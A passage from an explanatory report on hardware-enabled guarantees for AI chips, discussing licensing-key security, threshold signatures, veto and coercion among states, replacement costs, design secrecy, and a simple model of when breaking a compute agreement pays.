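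The licensor's private key becomes the obvious target because a thief could use it to unlock every chip that accepts its signatures. Revocation wouldn't help because nobody can change the public key in the chips. Petrie recommends using different keys for different batches and requiring several independent parties to sign. Threshold signatures would suit this design because the parties can renew their shares without changing the public key.

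Losing the licensor's key would be as serious as having it stolen, because every chip would stop once its allowance ran out. Backups prevent that but give thieves more copies to target, whereas a key split into five shares, any three of which suffice, would survive the loss of two.

### Deadlock, veto and coercion

Petrie doesn't settle who should grant licences. If k of n parties must sign, any n − k + 1 of them can block a licence by refusing. With three states, the choices are:

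| Signatures needed | Keys a thief must steal | States that must refuse to block a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |

Raising the threshold makes theft harder but blackmail easier.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* examines this problem for flexHEGs that enforce shared rules. Any change to the rules would need signatures from all the major states, and each version of the rules would expire after, say, three months. If the states couldn't agree on the next version, every device would lock. A state that had secretly learned to bypass the locks on its own chips could therefore refuse to sign and disable everyone else's chips.

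The proposed remedy is to let a majority extend the current rules. With three states, two could still threaten to withhold an extension from the third. If one signature were enough, a state could agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones in its own data centres. Devices could report which version they were running, but the state might claim that some of them had been lost in transit. Another idea is to keep each state's key in a device that numbers everything it signs and refuses to sign conflicting versions. The details need more research, and this scheme would again depend on protecting a key from its owner.

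If seven votes out of ten were enough to set the rules themselves, a state with three votes couldn't stop the others from slowing down a type of chip that only it used. Major states would therefore probably demand a veto. A guaranteed minimum of small-scale computing would make both deadlock and being outvoted less damaging, but it would be hard to build into early devices.

For operating licences, the same report suggests that a signature from any one major state could be enough. Disabling somebody's chips would then require all of those states to refuse to sign. This protects well against coercion, but a thief would need only one state's key. Each of those states could also license its own chips forever, so the system could restrain smugglers but not the states themselves.

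Baker and colleagues describe a version in which the verifier would learn about every licence but couldn't refuse any. A few of the inspected state's own chips would grant the licences, and the verifier would monitor all communication with them. The state could keep spare licensing chips somewhere secure in case of sabotage.

### Cost, secrecy and power

Replacing insecure accelerators would be expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and NVIDIA shipped nearly 4 million data-centre GPUs in 2023 alone. Monitoring devices can be added to existing accelerators, though a precise system might need millions of them. The off-switch takes up little space on a chip, but leading designers would have to cooperate, and it would take years to reach most data centres. A flaw in the security blocks could also stop legitimate work.

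Chip companies would object to showing their designs to a rival state. Flashbots says that manufacturers' contracts usually forbid customers from publishing a chip's layout, and that Common Criteria, the scheme that certified Infineon's chips, rewards designers for keeping their designs secret. Baker and colleagues reply that disclosure can be limited to the parts that matter for security, and that thieves have reportedly already taken much of the leading chips' design information. A separate guarantee processor is a better answer because its design can be public while the accelerator's stays private. The participating states are the main suspects and would know the processor's design anyway, so keeping it secret would mostly shut out independent reviewers.

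The objection about power is harder to answer. Whoever controls the licences can shut down other people's computers, and NVIDIA has said its chips should not have this kind of kill switch. Petrie and colleagues reply that flexHEGs used only for verification give governments no new means of coercion, since users can refuse to verify. That is a fair defence of verification, though users who refuse might be penalised. It doesn't cover licences. Petrie and colleagues also argue that governments convinced of a danger comparable to nuclear weapons would impose some form of oversight anyway, but a government could send inspectors without putting a switch in every chip.

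Rival states have a further reason to prefer verification to locks. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* models a state deciding whether to break an agreement and race for dominance in AI. If keeping the agreement is worth 1, breaking it is worth

W (1 − c) q

where W is the value of winning the race, c is the chance of a catastrophe that ruins both sides, and q is the chance of winning after breaking the agreement first. With W = 1.5 and c = 10%, breaking the agreement pays only if q is above about 74%. Under a verification-only agreement, the other side can respond as soon as it detects the violation, which keeps q closer to 50%. If the agreement relies on locks, a state that has stolen the licensing key can unlock its own chips while its rival's stay locked, and q could be much higher.
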